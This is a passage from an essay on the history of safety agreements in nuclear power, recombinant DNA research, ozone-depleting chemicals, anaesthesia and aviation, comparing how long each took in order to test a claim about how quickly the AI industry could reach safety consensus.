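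In 1977 Representative Morris Udall held hearings and asked the NRC for an independent summary. The NRC instead appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the whole study. They reported in September 1978, after a year's work. They praised the fault trees and recommended that regulators use such methods more. But they concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty, had not dealt properly with earthquakes, fires and human error, and had been too optimistic about evacuation. According to the NRC's short history of the study, the Lewis report called some of the calculations "indefensible" and objected to the summary's "soothing tones".

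In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and warned against using the study's absolute figures uncritically. The agency still accepted that the study contained important insights, but newspapers reported that it had found the study unreliable. Thomas Murley, an official who had worked with Rasmussen, remembered a "chilling effect on the staff".

### Three Mile Island

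At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down as it should have, but its fuel kept producing heat. A maintenance error kept backup water from arriving. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, though the control panel indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped through the valve. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The containment held nearly all the radioactive material, and the public received very little radiation.

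The accident at Three Mile Island was a small leak made worse by human error. The Reactor Safety Study had ranked such accidents as a greater risk than large pipe breaks. It had not predicted the exact sequence, in which operators turned off equipment they needed, and Surry, one of the plants it analyzed, had different steam generators. But officials who had concentrated on the largest pipe breaks could now see that they had neglected small leaks and human error. Panels that investigated the accident called for more risk assessment, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman was describing probabilistic risk assessment as important to licensing and new designs.

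Part of the Three Mile Island accident had already happened at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant of similar design. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open there and the crew cut back the emergency cooling, but they discovered the open valve in time. Nobody passed an effective warning to the crew at Three Mile Island, and that failure led the industry to found its own body for sharing such lessons. As with the TWA crash near Dulles, people who had learned of the danger from a near miss had no reliable way to tell others.

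### From the safety goals to the 1998 guide

The NRC now had a method but no official answer to the question of how safe a reactor should be. It tried out interim goals from 1983 and adopted final ones in August 1986. The commissioners wanted reactors to add almost nothing to the risks that people already faced, and set two numerical goals:

- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of dying in all other accidents.
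- For people within ten miles, the risk of dying from a cancer that the plant causes should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of dying from cancer for all other reasons.

Accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so the first goal comes to about 5 in 10 million. Cancer killed about 2 in 1,000, so the second comes to about 2 in a million. The NRC later added a target of core damage no more than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, which engineers could check more easily.

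The NRC uses these goals to judge whether the industry needs new rules, and it does not close a plant just because its calculated risk exceeds them. In 1988 the NRC asked every plant to look for its own weaknesses, and operators responded with PRAs. That year it also required plants to prepare for a complete loss of alternating current, a danger that the Reactor Safety Study had identified 13 years earlier.

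A second major study, in December 1990, covered five plants and used 15 more years of operating experience. Its conclusions were similar to the first study's, but its risk estimates were lower. The yearly chance of core damage from faults inside the plant came to about one in 25,000 at Surry and one in 250,000 at Grand Gulf in Mississippi. Plants that met the same rules could therefore differ tenfold in calculated risk. Officials could not have learned this by checking each plant against a list of credible accidents.

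In August 1995 the NRC said it would increase its use of PRA "in all regulatory matters", as far as the methods and data allowed, while keeping its older rules. The statement, quoted in the NRC's history of its risk-informed programmes, also says that officials should use PRA to reduce "unnecessary conservatism". In 1998 the NRC published a guide for companies that want to change a plant, for instance by testing a pump less often. The company calculates how much the change would raise the yearly chance of core damage. The NRC treats an increase of less than one in a million as very small. It will consider an increase of up to one in 100,000 if the plant's total yearly chance stays below one in 10,000. It also looks at safety margins and backup systems.

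Robert Budnitz, a physicist who had sat on the Lewis committee, said in 2015 that the Reactor Safety Study had missed no important accident sequences and that its estimates of their frequencies were "more or less right". He had spent much of his career in the field, so he was not a neutral judge. The world's reactors have also not run long enough to test such estimates closely.

### What Chernobyl and Fukushima added

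In April 1986, operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, ran a reactor in an unstable state during a test, with important safety systems switched off. When they tried to shut it down, a design flaw made the power surge, and the reactor exploded. The reactor had no Western-style containment. About 30 workers and firefighters died within a few months, and the authorities eventually moved some 350,000 people from their homes.

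American reactors did not have that design flaw, so the accident provided little evidence about the probabilities in American PRAs. But it exposed gaps in the harms and causes that analysts considered. They had studied equipment faults and operators' mistakes far more than organisations in which staff bypass safety systems to finish a task. The International Atomic Energy Agency began using the term "safety culture" for what such organisations lacked. The accident also spread contamination across Europe. The NRC adopted its safety goals four months after the accident, but both of its numerical goals count only deaths, within ten miles at most, and do not cover the loss of homes and farmland.

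In March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima plant, and the reactors shut down normally. The emergency generators started, but a tsunami flooded them less than an hour later, and the cores of three reactors melted. The plant's owner had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres could reach the site, where the defences were designed for about 6 metres. Managers asked for more research. Because they had not formally accepted the danger, it was still "unknown" in the oil companies' terms.

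Most PRAs had examined one reactor at a time and assumed that the staff could concentrate on it. At Fukushima, a single flood disabled several reactors together. Nobody died of acute radiation sickness, but local authorities have attributed more than 2,000 deaths to the evacuation and the hardship that followed. The evacuation was a safety measure, but a risk assessment that counts only radiation deaths would leave these deaths out.

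In 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to keep portable pumps and generators for such emergencies. It did not act on a proposal from the same year to adopt a single risk-management framework for all its work, according to Bartel.

### Dating the four milestones

The list of credible accidents and the assessment of severe ones reached the milestones at very different times.

| Milestone | Design-basis accidents | Severe accidents, through PRA |
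|---|---|---|
| 1. Naming the hazard | 1947 | 1957, when Brookhaven estimated the worst case |
| 2. Sharing scope and method | 1971, when the AEC's general design criteria took effect | 1975 for a first full method, 1995 for official acceptance |
| 3. Setting an acceptance criterion | 1962, as a dose limit | 1986, as goals that do not bind individual plants |
| 4. Making the practice required | Late 1950s, as a condition of each licence | 1989 for new standard designs; common at existing plants by the mid-1990s |

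The United States had a binding dose limit 5 years after Shippingport started up and shared design criteria after 14. It adopted numerical safety goals after 29 years and committed to using PRA in all its regulation after 38.

The history of nuclear power supports Karnofsky's explanation better than the histories of boilers and medicines do. Officials were asking for accident probabilities by 1950, and GE tried to supply them, but until the late 1960s nobody had adequate methods or data. Ignorance explains most of the delay in those two decades, and much less of the delay in the twenty years after 1975. By then the method existed, but the AEC's attempt to use it for publicity had damaged trust in it. Before the method existed, the AEC still licensed reactors, using lists of credible accidents, and it later found that the lists had emphasised the wrong ones.

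### Low doses and the 2025 order

Regulators also had to decide how much radiation people could receive when nothing went wrong. Large doses cause cancer, and the risk rises with the dose. At low doses the effect is too small to measure reliably. Regulators therefore use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose adds risk in proportion to its size.

On a common estimate, if 10,000 people each received 1 rem, about 5 more of them would die of cancer. About 2,000 would die of cancer anyway, and chance alone would typically shift that total by around 40, so no study of that size could detect the extra 5. Critics of the model point out that cells can repair damage, and some argue that low doses are harmless or even beneficial.

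When the NRC last overhauled its radiation rules, in 1991, it acknowledged that scientists had not firmly established the effects of very low doses. It adopted the linear model as a cautious policy assumption, because there was no convincing evidence of a safe threshold. The rules limited workers to 5 rem a year and also required employers to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. Countries still did not fully agree. International experts recommended an average of 2 rem a year for workers, but the NRC kept its limit of 5.

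In 2015 petitioners asked the NRC to abandon the linear model. It refused in 2021 because none of the leading scientific advisory bodies supported the claim that low doses are beneficial. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency, by executive order, to reconsider both the model and ALARA, asserting that they lacked a "sound scientific basis". The order also set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050. It gave the agency 18 months, until 23 November 2026, to overhaul its rules, according to *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (Nuclear News, 2026).

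In its proposed rule of July 2026, the NRC found no scientific consensus on a threshold for cancer and no ready alternative to the linear model. It cited research suggesting that any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem, far below what workers are already allowed to receive in a year. It therefore declined to adopt limits that treated every dose below them as harmless, which the order had told it to consider. It also kept the main dose limits for workers and the public.

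The NRC did propose to abolish ALARA, the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". Employers would instead have to take set precautions at set doses, such as training workers who might receive more than 0.1 rem a year and monitoring those who might receive more than 0.5 (Zhang, *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*, 2026). Below the limit of 5 rem, a company could decline further protection by showing that it cost too much. The proposal gave $5,200 for each rem avoided per person as an example of a reasonable ceiling. At 5 deaths per 10,000 rem, that is about $10 million for each death prevented.

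The NRC argues that inspectors and companies had come to read "reasonably achievable" as "possible", and spent money on tiny reductions that did little for health. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, had made the same complaint. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, saw no technical or practical basis for the change and accused the government of serving companies that would profit from it.

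The NRC is probably right about inconsistency, since companies differed widely in what they would spend to avoid the same dose. Its claims about cost are harder to believe. The draft analysis estimates that industry would save $9.53 million a year. Even if all of that went to the country's 90-odd power reactors, each would save only about $100,000 a year. But the estimate excludes some savings that were too uncertain, and the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expects companies designing new reactors to benefit most.

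The unchanged dose limits would also have more exceptions. Some workers could exceed the annual limit if their total over several years stayed low enough, and companies could apply for higher limits for members of the public. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) adds that the plan would raise the dose limits for radioactive material that plants release. Pappas's *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (2026) points out that people living nearby could then receive more radiation. Existing plants could keep their present programmes, so doses may not rise much at first.

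The order has therefore reopened the question of acceptable risk much more than the question of how radiation causes harm. The linear model remains in place despite a direct challenge from the president, but the rule that has applied it in everyday practice for half a century may be dropped. The proposal would also let analysts treat a dose of 10 rem as acceptable in certain design-basis accidents. This would replace older tests that required doses to be "well within" a limit or only a "small fraction" of it.

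The changes are not final. The NRC first planned to have the radiation rule ready on the day of the president's deadline, but by September the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank, listed it for 17 February 2027. The Energy Department, which oversees its own reactors, had already dropped ALARA in 2025 without asking for public comment. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a second NRC proposal, which would revise reactor licensing. In October the NRC finalised a narrower rule that lets companies support their applications with data from reactors tested by the Energy Department or the military.

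In November the NRC also announced a rule narrowing the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the successor to Teller's committee. The committee will focus on new designs and other questions that matter most for safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Its chairman supported the change, which the NRC says will help it meet the order's deadlines for licensing reactors.

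## Cases where agreement came within months or a few years

Some groups have agreed much faster than the American officials who were still rewriting their radiation rules in 2026, 79 years after the AEC set up Teller's committee. Biologists who worked with DNA had federal safety guidelines 23 months after some of them publicly called for a pause. In October 1986 American anaesthetists adopted national standards for monitoring patients during surgery, two months after Harvard's hospitals published theirs. Such cases are the best evidence against Karnofsky's estimate of decades, but how quick they look depends on which event is counted as the start.

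| Case | First use | Hazard named | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments with recombinant DNA | Early 1970s in laboratories, 1982 for the first medicine | 1971 | 1976 |
| Chemicals that destroy ozone | About 1930 | 1974 | 1987 |
| Monitoring during anaesthesia | 1846 | 1848 | 1986 |
| Industry inspections of nuclear plants | 1957 | 1947 | 1979 |
| A joint target for airline safety | 1914 | By 1926 | 1997 |

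Measured from first commercial use, four of the five took at least 22 years. Only the biologists agreed before anyone was selling a product.

### Recombinant DNA

In June 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, called Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, to object to an experiment. Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Pollack worried that the virus might also cause cancer in people. Berg dismissed the objection at first, but after talking to colleagues he gave up the experiment within a few months, according to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025).

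By 1973 biologists could cut DNA from different species and join the pieces into what they called recombinant DNA. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the dangers. Berg and ten others replied in July 1974 with a public letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria or other cells. Nobody had been hurt, and they acknowledged that their concern was about "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

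The letter also called for an international meeting, which took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the press. On the last day, participants debated a draft statement section by section and voted by show of hands.

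The biologists had no data from which to calculate the chance of an accident, so they relied on judgement, as nuclear officials did with their lists of credible accidents. They agreed that the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk, even though the first estimates would be largely intuitive. The published summary, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), describes four levels of containment, from the lowest, where researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat or smoke at work, to the highest, where they worked behind air locks and showered on leaving. For the riskier experiments, they also had to use bacteria and viruses that could barely multiply outside a laboratory. They agreed to postpone a few experiments, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous germs.

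The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, turned the principles into detailed guidelines and issued them on 23 June 1976. A laboratory that ignored them could lose its funding. Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time, recalled in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that by then the voluntary agreement was losing its hold on scientists and several towns were threatening to impose their own rules.

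Within six months the guidelines needed revising. The biologists who wrote them had consulted too few experts on infection, who knew that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. But the NIH had not included a procedure for changing the rules, and by then the research had become publicly controversial. Environmentalists sued, and members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research, none of which passed, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The NIH did not relax the guidelines until January 1979, when it exempted many experiments and set out how to make further changes. The first rules had come 23 months after the letter, and loosening them took another 30.

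No epidemic has come from this research. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, judge that the early fears were greatly overstated, but still call the process a success because it let scientists reconsider the risks as they learned more. That is a fair description of the later guidelines, but the first ones hardly changed for two and a half years.

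Several things made the agreement possible. Most of the people who had to agree belonged to one profession, and many depended on the same source of money. Microbiologists already had methods for containing dangerous germs. The scientists also wanted to resume their experiments, and common rules would let them. But countries did not all adopt the same rules. British officials set minimum requirements and judged cases as they arose, while the Americans wrote a long code. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts that European molecular biologists compared the two systems in 1976 and left each country to choose.

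### What Asilomar left out

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, said in his opening remarks that recombinant DNA was possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, but that the meeting "is not designed to deal with that question". Just before the conference, one of its working groups had called for a treaty against altering microbes for any military purpose. The organisers left this proposal out of the statement that participants voted on. When some participants insisted that certain experiments should never take place, Berg proposed a compromise that scientists would not do them with the containment then available. Cobb reports that the Soviet Union had already started a secret programme to make weapons with the technique.

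A resolution against biological weapons at Asilomar would probably not have stopped the Soviet programme. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons and came into force a month after the meeting. But without a resolution, the scientists' agreement covered accidents but not deliberate harm, which was the most dangerous use of their work.

The programme covered ethical and legal concerns, but the participants paid little attention to ecology and did not consider patents, the effects on farmers and consumers, or the release of modified organisms outside the laboratory. In *CRISPR Democracy* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2015), Hurlbut, Saha and Jasanoff call Asilomar "a poor model" for governing gene editing, a newer and more precise way of changing DNA. They argue that the scientists reduced the question to the risks they understood best, and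 that those who wrote the recommendations stood to gain most from permissive rules. Senator Edward Kennedy complained at the time that the scientists were making public policy "in private". That was only partly true, since 21 journalists attended, but nobody at the meeting represented the wider public or came from a developing country.

The questions Asilomar had left out came up again when companies began selling genetically modified crops in the 1990s. Protesters destroyed test plots, shoppers boycotted the food, and governments fought over import restrictions at the World Trade Organization. Hurlbut and colleagues see this as the public reopening what Asilomar had closed. A wider agenda might have prevented some of that conflict, but 155 people probably could not have settled questions about biological warfare and the future of farming in four days. The organisers got a quick agreement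 on laboratory safety largely because they asked participants to agree on little else. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, wrote that "half a decade of recriminations and anxiety" followed before relations between scientists and the public recovered.

### The ozone layer

Governments had to agree on how to protect the ozone layer while companies were earning large sums from the chemicals that damaged it. Thomas Midgley, the engineer who had led the search that found the petrol additive tetraethyl lead, helped develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants around 1930. CFCs were not flammable or poisonous, unlike the gases refrigerators had used until then. By the early 1970s manufacturers were also using them in spray cans and to make foam.

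In June 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, pointed out that the same stability allowed CFCs to drift up to the stratosphere. There, strong ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine, which would react with ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end, so it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it. Ozone absorbs most of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer.

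CFC makers said the idea that their products destroyed ozone was only a hypothesis. Many American consumers stopped buying aerosol sprays anyway, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most of them. This was easy because manufacturers could use other gases or sell pumps and roll-on sticks. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators and foams. The threat also seemed smaller for a time. In 1979 the National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer, but by 1984 its estimate was 2 to 4 per cent.

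In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 per cent since the 1960s, a loss no model had predicted. Negotiations on binding limits began in December 1986, and 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987.

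The countries that signed the Montreal Protocol agreed to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve it by the late 1990s. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals could delay the limits by ten years. Members also had to restrict trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. A July draft from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) shows that, two months before the signing, negotiators had still not decided whether to include halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. The final text froze halon consumption from 1992 but did not require cuts. It left out several other chemicals that destroy ozone, including two common solvents.

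Scientists also had not established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. In the month that governments signed, NASA was flying aircraft through it to find out. The negotiators accepted the general case against CFCs before they had the strongest evidence for it.

The main producers had become easier to persuade. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. In 1986 DuPont publicly supported international limits. It had worked on substitutes in the 1970s and thought it could bring some to market within about five years if regulation created the demand. Like the boiler makers, it also preferred one rule for everyone, because it feared that Congress would restrict American producers while European ones carried on. DuPont did not promise to stop making CFCs altogether until March 1988, after scientists had linked the ozone hole to chlorine.

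The 1987 limits were too weak to stop chlorine from building up in the stratosphere, even if every country had met them. But UNEP's *The 1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) includes a separate article that required members to assess and review the controls at least every four years. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in developed countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. They also created a fund to help poorer countries switch. Governments took three years to tighten the limits, about as long as the NIH took to correct a rule that was too strict, although far more parties had to agree.

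For over 40 years, nobody knew that CFCs were dangerous. After Molina and Rowland explained why they might be, the world took 13 years to set binding limits through the ozone treaty. The formal talks on those limits took nine months of that time.

### Monitoring patients under anaesthesia

Anaesthetists had much less to learn about the hazards of their work. A dentist in Boston gave the first famous public demonstration of ether in October 1846, and in January 1848 a 15-year-old girl in England died under chloroform while a doctor was removing her toenail. A large American study of operations between 1948 and 1952 found that anaesthesia caused or contributed to the death of one in every 1,560 patients who received it.

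By the early 1980s, many of the remaining anaesthetic disasters in healthy patients happened because nobody noticed in time that the patient was not getting enough oxygen. A breathing tube might come loose, or the anaesthetist might put it into the gullet instead of the windpipe. In 1982 a national television programme told Americans that thousands of them would die or suffer brain damage from such accidents each year. Lawsuits were driving up the price of insurance. Nine Harvard teaching hospitals shared an insurer, and anaesthetists accounted for a far larger share of its payouts than of the people it covered.

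The heads of the nine anaesthesia departments adopted common standards in 1985, and a medical journal published the standards in August 1986. They required an anaesthetist to stay in the room throughout the operation and check blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes. The team also had to monitor breathing and circulation continuously and use an alarm that sounded if the breathing circuit disconnected. On 21 October 1986 the American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted similar standards for the whole country.

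Most of this was already good practice, and most hospitals had the equipment. The standards did not require newer devices that later came to symbolise safe anaesthesia, such as the pulse oximeter, a clip that shines light through a finger to estimate the oxygen in the blood. Few hospitals had enough oximeters in 1986, so the society only encouraged their use. It made them compulsory from 1990, once they were common. The profession could agree quickly because the first standards required what its members could already do.

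John Eichhorn, who led the drafting at Harvard, later counted serious accidents among relatively healthy patients at the nine hospitals. Before the standards, anaesthesia alone caused 10 accidents, five of them fatal, in 757,000 operations. Afterwards it caused one accident, which was not fatal, in 244,000 operations.

The rate of accidents fell by more than two-thirds, but the numbers are small. About 24 per cent of the operations took place after the standards, so if nothing had changed, each of the 11 accidents would have had a 24 per cent chance of falling in that period. The chance that no more than one of them did so is:

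0.76¹¹ + 11 × 0.24 × 0.76¹⁰ ≈ 0.2

Luck alone would therefore produce a result at least this good about one time in five. Some hospitals had also begun using oximeters during those years, which makes it harder to attribute the result to the written standards.

Later evidence did not settle the question. In a trial of about 20,000 patients, mostly in Denmark, teams with oximeters detected low oxygen many times more often than teams without them, but their patients were no less likely to die. At Harvard's earlier accident rate, a trial that size would have, on average, less than one serious accident, so it could hardly have shown a benefit. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine wrote that deaths from anaesthesia had fallen from about 2 in 10,000 in the early 1980s to about 1 in 200,000 or fewer. Robert Lagasse, an anaesthetist in New York, disputed this in 2002. He found a rate of about 1 in 13,000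 at his own hospitals and pointed out that researchers had counted different patients and defined an anaesthetic death in different ways.

Anaesthesia has very probably become safer, since drugs, training and equipment all improved. Nobody knows how much the 1986 standards contributed. The profession had agreed to them without proof that they would save lives, because watching the patient was cheap and almost nobody could object to it.

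### Two industry bodies

The companies that owned American nuclear plants opened the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. President Jimmy Carter's panel on the accident had recommended such a body, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Every company that ran or was building a nuclear station joined. INPO sends teams of experienced staff, many on loan from other plants, to inspect and grade each station. It also circulates reports of near misses. The industry had no such reports when the crew at Davis-Besse found their stuck valve.

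Only a few dozen companies had to agree, and each could suffer from the others' mistakes, since a second accident might have closed the whole industry. Under American law, every nuclear operator must also help pay for a major accident at any plant. Reddy, in an essay on insurance and AI, argues that this gave each operator a strong reason to watch the rest. Years of federal regulation had already settled what a plant had to withstand, so INPO could concentrate on how well people ran it.

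In 1979 the companies agreed to create INPO and let it inspect them. They did not agree on an acceptable level of risk, which was still for the NRC to decide, and they kept the inspection grades secret from the public. Much of the content of their agreement came later. INPO did not publish its *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* until November 2004, two years after workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid.

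The inspections also had limited force on their own. During the 1980s INPO repeatedly criticised the management of Peach Bottom, one of the plants in the Reactor Safety Study, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. Peer pressure worked only after the shutdown, when INPO's president wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board and the company's top executives soon left. The industry's record did improve, with automatic shutdowns falling from about seven a year per American reactor in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. The NRC was tightening its own rules over the same period, so the improvement was not due to INPO alone.

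Airlines already had a long history of regulation when they joined manufacturers, unions and government agencies to form the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in 1997. The previous year, two crashes, off Long Island and in the Florida Everglades, had killed 340 people. Accidents per departure had fallen only slightly in 20 years, according to the National Academies' *Recommended Safety Management Process*, and traffic was growing by around 5 per cent a year. A presidential commission called for a much lower rate of fatal accidents, and the team set out to cut the risk of death on American commercial flights by 80 per cent within ten years.

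The team's members studied past accidents, listed precautions that might have prevented them, and chose those they expected to reduce risk the most for the effort. One they chose was equipment that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. They could start quickly because investigators had already worked out the causes of most crashes. Some airlines were also analysing data from routine flights. Working groups of officials and industry representatives had backed such programmes in January 1995, according to AVweb's *Report from the Aviation Safety Initiative Review*. The team did not have to cover private flying, which kills more Americans in most years than airline flying does.

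The team reported a fall of 83 per cent, slightly better than its target. Fatal crashes are so rare that a few can change the rate greatly, and measuring from the mid-1990s made a large fall easier to achieve. But the improvement lasted, and after a crash near Buffalo killed 50 people in February 2009, American airlines had no other major fatal crash until the collision near Reagan airport in January 2025. Barnett estimates that the worldwide risk to passengers halved between 1988–97 and 1998–2007, so part of the American improvement would probably have happened anyway.

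Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, use aviation and nuclear power to argue that voluntary schemes can help make frontier AI safer. They draw four lessons from each industry and turn them into five recommendations for AI industry groups and two for national regulators. They value the expertise and money that companies can bring, but think voluntary schemes deserve more scrutiny as governments come to rely on them. They also qualify their findings before applying them to AI. Because they picked two industries in which industry groups had been important to safety, their cases can show how cooperation works but not how often it succeeds. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found few attempts at self-governance, mainly because few technologies are very powerful and governments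 developed many of those that are.

Both industries also had a regulator that could close a plant or ground an aircraft. William Reilly, who co-chaired the presidential commission on the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, thought the oil industry might copy INPO, but only in addition to strong federal regulation. Close cooperation with industry can also weaken a regulator. In 2008 Congress heard that FAA officials had let Southwest Airlines keep flying planes that had missed required inspections. According to AeroSafety World (2008), the central concern was whether the agency had become too "cozy" with airlines and had let some avoid penalties by voluntarily reporting violations without fixing the underlying problems.

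## What made agreement slow or quick

Congress required a real test of steamboat boilers 45 years after Fulton's first commercial voyage. Biologists had safety guidelines six years before anyone sold a medicine made with recombinant DNA. Part of that difference comes from the industries and part from the choice of dates. Times in the table below start at first commercial use, except those for medicines, which start at the 1906 act, and those for complex aircraft systems, which start at the first automatic landing on a passenger flight. The table omits INPO and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team because both built on rules regulators had already made.

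| Case | First use | 1. Hazard named | 2. Shared scope and method | 3. Acceptance criterion | 4. Practice common or required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | 1807 | 1817 | 1852 | 1852 | 1852 |
| Leaded petrol | 1923 | 1922 | Mid-1980s | 1973 | 1973 |
| Medicines: safety | 1906 | By 1906 | Mid-1960s | 1938 | 1938 |
| Medicines: effectiveness | 1906 | By 1906 | 1969 | 1962 | 1962 |
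| Aviation: licensing | 1914 | By 1926 | 1947 | None | 1926 |
| Aviation: complex systems | 1965 | 1960s | 1982 | 1970 | 1970 |
| Nuclear: credible accidents | 1957 | 1947 | 1971 | 1962 | Late 1950s |
| Nuclear: severe accidents | 1957 | 1957 | 1995 | 1986 | Mid-1990s |
| Recombinant DNA | 1982 | 1971 | 1975 | None | 1976 |
| CFCs | About 1930 | 1974 | 1987 | 1987 | 1987 |
| Monitoring under anaesthesia | 1846 | 1848 | 1986 | None | 1986 |

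Several of these dates are judgement calls. For example, leaded petrol counts as regulated from the EPA's first order to reduce its lead content, although American drivers could buy leaded petrol for another 23 years.

Karnofsky's claim covers both common understanding and widely used practice. The last column below comes closest to testing it, because it gives the time until an industry had reached both milestone 2 and milestone 4.

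| Case | Years from first use to practice | Years from naming to practice | Years from first use to shared method and practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | 45 | 35 | 45 |
| Leaded petrol | 50 | 51 | About 62 |
| Medicines: safety | 32 | At least 32 | About 59 |
| Medicines: effectiveness | 56 | At least 56 | 63 |
| Aviation: licensing | 12 | 0 to 12 | 33 |
| Aviation: complex systems | 5 | Up to 10 | 17 |
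| Nuclear: credible accidents | About 0 | About 10 | 14 |
| Nuclear: severe accidents | About 38 | About 38 | About 38 |
| Recombinant DNA | −6 | 5 | −6 |
| CFCs | About 57 | 13 | About 57 |
| Monitoring under anaesthesia | 140 | 138 | 140 |

The median is 38 years in the first column, 32 in the second and 45 in the third. Eight of the eleven cases took more than 30 years by the third measure.

The totals for individual industries change much more depending on which start and end dates are used. The total for CFCs falls from 57 years to 13 if the count starts when Molina and Rowland named the hazard. The total for anaesthesia falls from 140 years to 4 if the count starts with the 1982 television programme about accidents. The total for boilers rises from 45 years to 108 if the count ends with the 1915 code for factories, and to 198 if it ends when South Carolina passed its law.

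CFCs are the only long case in which most of the delay came before anyone had described the hazard. In the other long cases, someone had described it within about ten years of first use, and often before first use. Missing evidence, which is Karnofsky's explanation for delay in AI, can still cause delay after someone has described a hazard, but other causes could also explain that delay.

### Five causes of delay

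The need to invent a method explains more of the delay in nuclear power than in other industries. The first 18 of the 38 years, up to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, were hard to avoid. It is a weaker explanation for the wait for proof that drugs work. Modern randomised trials date from the 1940s, but Lind had compared treatments for scurvy two centuries earlier. A government that wanted better evidence in 1906 could have paid for comparisons cruder than the streptomycin trial but far better than letters from doctors. Industries also managed with rough methods while they waited for good ones, as the AEC did with its lists of credible accidents.

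Evidence accumulates slowly, and only if someone collects it. Scientists needed to learn whether CFCs destroyed ozone and whether small amounts of lead harmed children. Governments kept funding ozone research and agreed on a treaty 13 years after the first warning. The American government left lead research to the industry, and Needleman's study came 53 years after the 1926 committee asked for more research.

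Accidents could end delays that had other causes, mostly by changing votes rather than knowledge, as the elixir deaths and thalidomide did. In another example, from Behrens and Özcan, Congress passed a safety law for federally owned dams in 1978 after several major failures, including the collapse of the Teton Dam in 1976. But some groups acted without a disaster, including the British officials who set a target for automatic landings, the AEC when it limited radiation doses, and the biologists at Asilomar. Some disasters also failed to bring lasting change. The explosion on the *Helen McGregor* produced no law, and the deaths at Bayway stopped sales of leaded petrol only briefly.

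Companies that had nothing to gain from a common rule, such as Ethyl, resisted longest. Boiler makers, drug companies and DuPont came to support common rules when they faced different ones in every state or country. Resistance therefore depends on what companies expect to happen without an agreement, and officials can change those expectations, as Massachusetts did when it wrote its own boiler rules.

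Somebody must also have the power to decide, as somebody did in the quicker cases. The NIH could withhold research money, and the AEC could refuse a licence. Nobody had similar power over factory boilers, and under the 1906 act nobody could keep an untested medicine off the market. But power didn't guarantee speed. The FAA could change its rule on hidden failures without anyone's permission, and still took 22 years.

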